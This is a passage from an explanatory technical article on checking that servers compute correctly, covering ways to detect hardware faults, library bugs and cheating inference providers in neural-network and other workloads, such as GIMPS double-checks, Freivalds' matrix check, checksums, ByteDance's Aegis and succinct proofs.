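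The server does no extra work, and checking an answer is often three to five times as fast as writing it, because the second machine can process all the tokens at once. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect with almost perfect accuracy whether a server had secretly reduced its weights to four bits.

Karvonen and colleagues found that small deviations were harder to detect when the accepted range included several types of hardware. When they combined results from A100 and H200 GPUs for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, their usual score could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a simulated bug that picked one of the two most probable tokens at random 1% of the time. The score could detect both problems when the two machines used the same hardware and software. Giving more weight to rare, large differences when combining the scores also helped.

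Karvonen and colleagues left another program for running the same model out of the accepted range because its results differed too much. The differences were about as large as those caused by storing some of the model's intermediate results in an 8-bit format. It is partly up to the client whether such a difference counts as a fault.

A server can also send a short summary of the model's internal calculations. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that one such method always detected a different model, prompt or number format. Karvonen and colleagues object that TOPLOC misses small changes, such as storing the weights less precisely, because it uses the same tolerance for all models. When they set the tolerance separately for each model, TOPLOC detected 4-bit weights very well, so the single tolerance seems to be most of the problem.

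These methods are good at finding a server that is always wrong in the same way, but a chip that makes one error in hundreds of thousands of answers would hardly change the average score.

A client can combine the two approaches by running every job on two matched servers and comparing the bits, then repeating a sample on a different platform with a tolerance. The matched pair catches nearly all errors from defective chips, and the sample can reveal bugs that the pair shares. Repeating 5% of the jobs adds about 5% of the cost of running one server, but it works much better against common bugs than rare ones. If a shared bug spoils one job in a million, the client will run 20 million jobs on average before the sample includes a spoiled one.

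### Changing the numbers but not the answer

In some computations, a client can vary the calculation and still compare the answers exactly. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) has done this for years. Its volunteers look for primes of the form 2ᴾ − 1, such as 31 (2⁵ − 1).

For most of its history, the project used the Lucas–Lehmer test. Starting with 4, a computer squares the number, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2ᴾ − 1. It does this *P* − 2 times, and 2ᴾ − 1 is prime if the final result is 0. For 31, where *P* is 5, the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0.

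GIMPS requires a second run on different hardware, and further runs if necessary, until two results agree. According to *Double check*, the second run is the same as the first except for a random shift. The shift works because multiplying a number by 2 and taking the remainder after division by 31 moves its five binary digits one place to the left, with the first digit going to the end. The second run can therefore start with 8, which is 4 shifted by one place. Each squaring doubles the shift, and the program also shifts the 2 that it subtracts:

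| Step | First run | Second run | Second run shifted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 25 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The processor multiplies different numbers in the two runs, so a defect or design bug that affects only certain numbers is unlikely to corrupt both results in the same way. This is a form of data diversity, like Ammann and Knight's slightly changed inputs, but here the client can recover the exact answer to the original question.

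The answers can also match on different types of computer. The programs multiply these huge numbers using floating-point arithmetic, but the correct result consists of whole numbers, so they round each value to the nearest one. As long as the rounding errors stay below one half, every properly working machine gets exactly the same answer, whatever order it adds in.

*Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search*, an encyclopedia article, says the second runs showed that 1.5% of the Lucas–Lehmer results were wrong even when the program had reported no serious error, and 50% when it had reported at least one. These runs could last weeks on home computers, so the rates don't apply to short jobs in a data centre. At an error rate of 1.5%, two independent runs would both be wrong about once in 4,400 cases, and they would rarely return the same wrong result.

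The shift doesn't protect against a fault that leaves zero as the final result, which makes the number look prime, because zero remains zero however far the program shifts it. Nor does it protect against a mistake in the program's method, which would affect both runs. *Triple check* says that volunteers must therefore confirm any new Mersenne prime on a different family of processor and with different software, to protect against errors in the design or manufacture of either. *On the Discovery of the 38th Known Mersenne Prime* (1999) reports that three independent parties, each with different hardware and software, confirmed a prime with 2,098,960 digits. The original test had taken 111 days on a Pentium II that its owner also used for other work.

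This is a sensible way to divide the effort. Ordinary results need only a second run with the same program, while the few results people care about most get different programs and hardware. GIMPS has since adopted a test that makes hardware errors very unlikely, but it still considers double-checking necessary to guard against program errors and forged results.

Neural networks are harder to vary in this way because they have no whole-number answer to round to. A client could double one of the matrices in a multiplication and halve the result. This normally changes only the exponents and leaves every rounding the same, so the results would still match bit for bit if the software added in a fixed order. But the significant digits would also stay the same, so a fault that depends on them, like the Pentium's division bug, would appear in both runs. Changing the significant digits usually changes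 the rounding too, and then the client again needs a tolerance to compare the results.

### Auditing servers for shared dependencies

Two providers with different names may still have a lot in common. Arun and colleagues warn that servers can suffer related faults if, for example, they run in the same third-party data centre. A client can ask providers about such dependencies, and can test some of the answers:

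| Possible dependency | What to ask for | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Processor model, revision and microcode version | Run calculations that trigger published bugs |
| Library and compiler | Names and version numbers | Compare the last digits of carefully chosen sums |
| Stored data | Hashes and original sources of all files | Compare the hashes with the publisher's |
| Data centre | Location and subcontractors | Difficult from outside |

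Rounding differences make answers harder to compare, but they help in an audit because they reveal the order of additions. Suppose a client asks a server to add 10²⁰, 1, −10²⁰ and 1 in the usual 64-bit floating-point format. A server that adds from left to right loses the first 1, because it is too small to change 10²⁰, and returns 1. A server that adds the numbers in pairs loses both 1s and returns 0. Yao and colleagues mention a tool, FPRev, that works out the order of additions on different hardware and software.

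If two supposedly different servers give the same last digits on many such sums, they may be using the same library. This is only a clue, since two libraries can add in the same order, and servers using RepOps should match by design. Different digits don't prove that the servers are independent, because one library may add in different orders on two GPUs and have the same bug on both.

An audit can also start from a failure, as one did at LHC@home, a BOINC project of the physics laboratory CERN. The project runs each simulation twice and accepts the result if both copies match. *Results discrepancies*, written by one of its developers, describes a case in which two volunteers' computers returned the same wrong result, although the project treats the chance of this as small enough to ignore. The developer ran the job again on several systems at CERN, with different compilers, through BOINC,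 and with a newer version of the program. All these runs agreed, which made a fault in the program or a compiler unlikely. The logs of the two volunteers' computers showed no sign of trouble.

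## Can a wrong result be caught without a second independent server?

Comparing answers failed at LHC@home because two computers returned the same wrong result. For some jobs, a client can instead test whether the answer has a property that only a correct answer would have. Suppose a server reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Finding these factors takes some searching, but the client can confirm them with a single multiplication. This check doesn't need a second server's answer, so it works even if the servers share a fault.

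### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result of a matrix multiplication much faster than by repeating it. Suppose a server multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices, A and B, and returns C. The client picks a random vector *r*, a list of *n* zeros and ones, and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. If C is correct, the two are equal for every *r*. The client only has to multiply a matrix by a vector three times (Raskhodnikova, *Randomness in Computing*, 2022).

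Each of these takes *n*² multiplications of numbers, so the check takes 3*n*². Multiplying two matrices the usual way takes *n*³. For *n* = 4,096, the check takes about 50 million multiplications and the product takes about 69 billion, or 1,365 times as many.

For a small example, let A have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 4), and let B have the rows (3, 1) and (2, 4). The first number in the product is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. A server whose core gets 5 for 2 × 3 returns 7 instead, so its C has the rows (7, 6) and (11, 17). The client could pick any of four vectors:

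| *r* | B*r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (1, 4) | (6, 17) | (6, 17) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (3, 2) | (8, 11) | (7, 11) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (4, 6) | (14, 28) | (13, 28) | Caught |

The client never does worse than this, however large the matrices are. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, at least one number in D isn't zero. Call it *d*, and suppose it is in row *i* and column *j*. Then entry *i* of D*r* is

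*d* × *r*ⱼ + *s*,

where *s* depends only on the other entries of *r*. Whatever those are, the result is *s* if *r*ⱼ is 0 and *s* + *d* if *r*ⱼ is 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the client misses the error with a probability of at most 1/2.

With *k* random vectors, the probability of missing an error is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty vectors bring it below one in a million and take about 1.5% of the computation of the original product when *n* is 4,096. The client can also choose the entries of *r* from a wider range. At most one value of *r*ⱼ hides the error, so with 1,000 values to choose from, a single vector misses it with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

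This bound holds for errors from any source, including design bugs, library bugs and cheating, as long as the client computes correctly and the server has no access to *r* before it returns C. If the server had access to *r* = (0, 1) beforehand, it could put anything in the first column of C and still pass the check.

The check saves no computation when the job is to multiply a matrix by a single vector, as a language model does when it writes one token for one user. Checkers can reduce the work at run time by generating and processing their random bits in advance, as Wasserman and Blum suggest in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*. A client that knows a model's weights W could pick a random vector *r* and compute *r*W once. Each time the server multiplies W by a vector *x* and returns *y*, the client compares (*r*W)*x* with *ry*. With 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about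 8,000 multiplications, while recomputing W*x* would take about 17 million. The client would still need the server to send the result of every layer, and would have to do the less demanding operations between layers itself.

### Checksums, and how rounding blurs them

In 1984, Huang and Abraham introduced a similar check called algorithm-based fault tolerance. It uses a vector of ones instead of a random vector. The computer adds up each row of C and compares the totals with A times the row totals of B. In the example, B's row totals are 4 and 6, so C's rows should add up to 14 and 28, but the first adds up to 13.

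In exact arithmetic, checking with a vector of ones always reveals a single wrong number in a row, but it misses two errors that cancel, such as one number too large by 1 and another too small by 1. Checking with a random vector of zeros and ones catches that pair half the time.

A second checksum can locate the error. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes one that multiplies each number in a row by its position before adding. Suppose a row should be 8, 6, 11, 17, with a plain total of 42 and a weighted total of 121. If the 11 becomes 9, the totals fall by 2 and 6. Since 6/2 = 3, the third number is wrong, and adding 2 corrects it.

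This repair assumes that each row contains at most one error. If the first and third numbers are both too small by 1, the totals fall by 2 and 4, just as they would if the second number alone were too small by 2. Adding 2 to the second number makes both totals look right but leaves three wrong numbers in the row. Defective GPUs often corrupt several numbers at regular intervals, so it is safer to use the checksum only to detect errors.

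Rounding causes a bigger problem. The two ways of reaching a row total round differently, so they disagree slightly even on a healthy chip, and the check needs a tolerance. Khosla explains that the classical tolerance is proportional to the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the format's rounding unit. Its derivation requires this product to be at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, the values are:

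| Format | Gap between 1 and the next number | Gap × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.00000012 | 0.0005 |
| FP16 | 0.00098 | 4 |
| BF16 | 0.0078 | 32 |

The formula therefore works in 32-bit arithmetic but not in the 16-bit formats common in AI, which is why Ma and colleagues ran their check on defective machines in 32 bits. According to Khosla, they found that the same check in BF16 raised false alarms on healthy machines. Models that calculate with whole numbers don't have this problem, because the totals match exactly.

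Khosla measured the BF16 tolerance instead of using the formula, but the check still missed about a quarter of single exponent flips, well above the preset limit of a tenth. One likely reason is that flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can shrink a number to almost nothing, which changes the row's total by no more than the number's original size. Khosla had expected errors to be harder to find in longer sums, but the check caught about the same share of flipped signs with 512 terms as with 8,192.

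How finely the check compared totals mattered much more. An earlier version that added all the rows into one total caught none of 1,800 errors in signs and less significant digits. Comparing each row separately caught 155 of 200 flipped signs.

A better remedy is to add up the row before the chip rounds it. Many AI chips take 16-bit inputs but add the products in 32 bits, and round only the final result to 16 bits. Gao and colleagues estimate that a checksum of the unrounded numbers can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than a checksum of the rounded numbers can. To use this method, the operator has to change the matrix multiplication code. Gao and colleagues' version slowed matrix multiplication on Ascend AI chips by 12% on average.

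### ByteDance's Aegis

ByteDance uses unrounded checksums in Aegis, a system that checks for SDC during training (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*). While a GPU is computing, Aegis looks for suspicious results and saves the few numbers needed to repeat those calculations. It repeats them later, mostly while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs, and compares the results bit by bit.

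For matrix products, Aegis compares row totals and, for some products, column totals. If a difference exceeds the tolerance, it schedules a repeat and temporarily raises the tolerance, for example by doubling it. After a period without alarms, it lowers the tolerance again. In tests with injected errors, checksums of the unrounded numbers caught nearly all errors about as large as the usual rounding differences, while checksums of the rounded numbers did so only for errors about 10,000 times larger.

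In attention, the shares that a token assigns to the "values" of other tokens add up to 1. The backward pass uses these shares to divide the gradient among the values, so the total stays the same. If the gradient is 10 and the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, the values receive 7 and 3. If a faulty circuit changed the second share to 0.4, the values would receive 11 in total. Aegis checks these totals, which takes far less computation than repeating the attention calculation.

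Aegis also checks calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard results from the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. If the software is deterministic, a healthy GPU gets the same bits both times. Aegis reduces each result to a short fingerprint, which records whether each bit position has an odd or even number of 1s across the numbers in the result, and compares the two fingerprints. Rounding doesn't affect the comparison because both calculations round the same way. But if a defect flips the same bit in two numbers that share a fingerprint, the flips cancel and the comparison misses them, and Alibaba's defective processors did tend to flip the same bits repeatedly.

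During 35 million GPU-hours of training, Aegis detected 18 SDC incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as a loss of NaN. Aegis found 12 incidents by repeating work and comparing the results, and six through checksums and related warnings. The checksums might have found more if ByteDance hadn't limited them to a sample of operations to save time. Aegis slowed test jobs on up to 1,024 GPUs by about 2.35% on average when it used checksums for every type of matrix product in training.

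The 18 incidents amount to one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, compared with the one per 3.5 million that Meta reported for training Llama 3. The GPUs differed, but a system that checks for silent errors should find more of them than engineers who investigate failures. Thirteen of the 18 incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment, and Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to the removal of faulty GPUs.

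One of the faults was in a GPU's memory. A number saved during the forward pass had one flipped bit when the GPU read it back, and the error-correcting code reported no error. Aegis detected the fault because the fingerprints differed.

Lei and colleagues also tested eight machines that had previously caused SDC, running a training job ten times on each. Aegis found all eight, though no single method within it did, while the vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, found two. The comparison is biased against the vendor's tests, because ByteDance had screened its GPUs with offline tests before using them, and these eight had passed. ByteDance had earlier measured a success rate of about 70% for such tests. The result may also overstate how well Aegis works if ByteDance first identified some of the eight machines with it.

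Other checks during the deployment found one faulty GPU that Aegis had missed, because the error was in an operation Aegis doesn't monitor. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed others.

### When the fault repeats exactly

Aegis confirms an error when the same GPU gives two different results for the same calculation, so it misses a mistake that the GPU repeats exactly. Suppose a defective matrix circuit always gets 5 for 2 × 3. The checksum might reveal a difference, because it involves other numbers, but repeating the calculation would give 5 again. Aegis would then treat the difference as rounding error and leave the wrong product in the training run.

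Lei and colleagues report that none of the faults they observed caused an error every time. On one defective GPU, only one of 50 identical training runs differed from the rest. However, Aegis can only confirm faults whose errors vary, so these results do not rule out GPU faults that produce consistent errors. Facebook's core 59 got 1.1⁵³ wrong in the same way every time, and repeating the work would not reveal a GPU defect that behaved like this.

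One part of Aegis looks for errors without repeating any computation. After each training step, it compares the checksum differences of GPUs that did the same operation on different text, and warns if one GPU's difference is far larger than the others', for example by a factor of a million. A large error that repeats exactly could trigger this warning. Of 21 warnings, 11 concerned GPUs with reproducible faults. Another six came from one GPU in which the existing diagnostic tools found nothing wrong.

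Repeating the work on another GPU, as SDCHunter does, also catches errors that recur identically when the first GPU reruns it. Using a different circuit in the same GPU might be enough. On one of ByteDance's faulty GPUs, the matrix circuits in one unit produced wrong results, while the vector circuits in the same unit produced the right ones from the same inputs. But the two kinds of circuit may round differently, so the comparison could need to allow for small differences.

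Aegis's confirmation step can make it miss errors caused by a design bug or a library bug. If a library leaves out part of a sum, the checksum can reveal the error because it computes the total in another way. But repeating the sum with the same library produces the same wrong bits, so Aegis dismisses the alarm. An operator looking for shared bugs would have to investigate these dismissed alarms. Aegis did catch one bug in ByteDance's training software, because the bug wrote data to the wrong part of memory and made the repeated results differ.

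### Program checkers and the Pentium

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of program checkers, which test whether another program has given the right answer to a particular input. A checker must accept the answer if the program has no bugs and reject a wrong answer with high probability, and Freivalds' check does both.

A checker can also run the suspect program on related inputs. If the program returns 5 for 2 × 3, the checker can pick a random number, such as 7, and have the program compute 2 × 7 and 2 × (3 + 7). The answers, 14 and 20, differ by 6 rather than 5, so at least one of the three products is wrong. If the chip fails on only a few pairs of numbers, most random choices avoid them, so repeating this with several random numbers and taking the most common difference gives the correct product. A program that recovers the right answer this way is called a corrector.

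In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, Blum and Wasserman (1996) propose building checkers and correctors into hardware and software to run throughout a chip's life. They specify some for multiplication and division on any processor.

The obvious way to check a division is to multiply the quotient by the divisor, but rounding can make the product differ slightly from the original number. In his introduction to Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Andrew Schulman divides 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 on an eight-digit pocket calculator and gets 1.3338204. Multiplying back gives 4,195,834.8, which is 0.2 too low even though the calculator works properly. With the flawed Pentium's quotient, the product is 256 too low, so a check with a tolerance of 1 would accept the calculator's answer and reject the Pentium's.

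Some of the Pentium's errors are much smaller. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) finds 1,738 wrong cases among 32-bit divisions. The first wrong binary digit is equally likely to be any from the 14th to the 23rd after the point, which is the last. A checker that tolerated a wrong last digit would miss about a tenth of these cases. It can catch them by multiplying the quotient by the divisor in the usual 64-bit format. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the product of two has at most 48 and fits exactly. The checker can then determine whether the quotient is the closest possible one.

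Checking a division by multiplication works on a flawed Pentium because the bug is in the divider, not the multiplier. After an error, a corrector can multiply the dividend and divisor by the same factor, such as 15/16, and divide again. The answer should stay the same, but the divisor no longer has the digits that lead to a missing table entry. A client with only flawed Pentiums could therefore still get the right answer.

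Some programs return evidence with each answer, which makes the answer easier to check. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call this evidence a witness in *Certifying Algorithms*. Suppose a client asks whether 1,000 people can form two teams with no enemies on the same team. If the answer is yes, the witness is a list of the two teams. If it is no, the witness is a ring of an odd number of people, each an enemy of the next. Neighbours in the ring would have to be on opposite teams, which is impossible with an odd number of people. The client can check either witness quickly, whereas two servers that both answer "no" without a witness could have made the same mistake.

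McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 algorithms that provide witnesses, but describe finding a suitable witness as an art. Finding one is hard for neural network training. No simple property distinguishes the right weights from slightly wrong ones, because the weights are right only if the server carried out every training step correctly.

### Succinct proofs

*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) showed that, under certain assumptions, every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. Cryptographers now call these certificates succinct proofs, and a client can check one with far less work than the computation took.

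In a simplified version, the server records every step of the computation, and each step must obey a rule. For a multiplication, the recorded result must equal the product of the recorded inputs. The server encodes the record so that any broken rule affects much of the encoded data, then commits to that data with a Merkle tree. The root of the tree determines a random selection of positions, which the server reveals and the client checks. If a broken rule spoils at least half of the positions, the chance that 40 random samples all miss it is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

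Suppose the server's core always gets 5 for 2 × 3. The record then contains a multiplication that breaks the rule for multiplication, so the proof almost certainly fails, even if the core repeats its mistake or every other server has the same defect. An error while the server is constructing the proof will normally make it fail too, even if the output is right. The client then has to run the job again, preferably on another chip. If every available chip has the same design bug, the client may get no valid proof, but this is better than accepting a wrong answer.

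The proof shows only that the output follows from the program and the input. If the program includes a library that adds numbers wrongly, a healthy server can produce a valid proof of the wrong sum. It can also produce a valid proof of a wrong result if the input file is damaged, or if a training program fails to clear the corrections from the previous step. The software that translates the program into rules can also have bugs. If it leaves out the rule for a multiplication, a proof can pass even though the record gives 2 × 3 as 5.

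The main obstacle for neural networks is the amount of work a proof requires. In 2025, Arun and colleagues put it at a minimum of 10,000 times the original computation. At that minimum, proving an answer that takes a GPU ten seconds would take about 28 hours on the same hardware, and proving a 54-day training run would take almost 1,500 years. Even if a proof system needed 100 times less work, proving the run would still take 100 times as much work as the run itself. Verde's overhead was much smaller, at 3.3-fold for training a small Llama model on two A100 servers. For now, proofs make more sense for short and valuable computations, such as a single operation on which two servers' results differ.

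### When the checker has the fault

A checker also runs on a chip, but an ordinary defect in that chip is a small risk because the check is so short. At Google's rates, a randomly chosen chip has about 2 chances in 10 billion of making an error in a given second. The client would accept a wrong result only if the checker made an error while checking a job that the server also got wrong, and that error hid the server's mistake.

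A design bug that the checker shares with the server is more dangerous. In the example with the wrong 7, suppose the client's chip also gets 5 for 2 × 3. If the client picks the vector (1, 0), the check multiplies 2 by 3, so it gets 7 instead of 8 and matches the server's wrong number. The vector (1, 1) still catches the error, because the check then multiplies 2 by 4. Only one of the four vectors now catches the error, so the chance that 20 random vectors all miss it rises from one in a million to about one in 300.

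Choosing the entries of *r* from 0 to 999 solves most of this problem, because the check then rarely has to multiply 2 by 3. A single vector misses the error about one time in 1,000, as on a healthy chip. Random numbers therefore protect the client against the checker's faults as well as the server's, but only if the faults affect few inputs.

The checker's software can also share a fault with the job it checks. Checksums rely on addition, so a checker that used PyTorch's faulty `torch.sum` could have failed on the same kind of data as the job. To avoid this, a client can write its own addition routine, which can be slow and simple because the check is short.

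Khosla's analysis program had a subtler bug. Some errors were so large that the difference between the two totals was no longer a finite number. When the program tested whether the difference was greater than the tolerance, the comparison came out false, so it counted the errors as missed. This lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points for some groups of exponent errors. A working checker with the same bug would have accepted some of the worst results. A client can look for such bugs by giving the checker deliberately wrong answers, including infinities and NaNs.

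McConnell and colleagues point out that a checker's code is often simple enough to formally prove correct, even when the program it checks is too complex for such a proof. Strictly, the proof would also have to cover the compiler, the operating system and the processor. An easier precaution is to run the same check on two processors of different designs, with separately written code, and accept the answer only if both checks pass.
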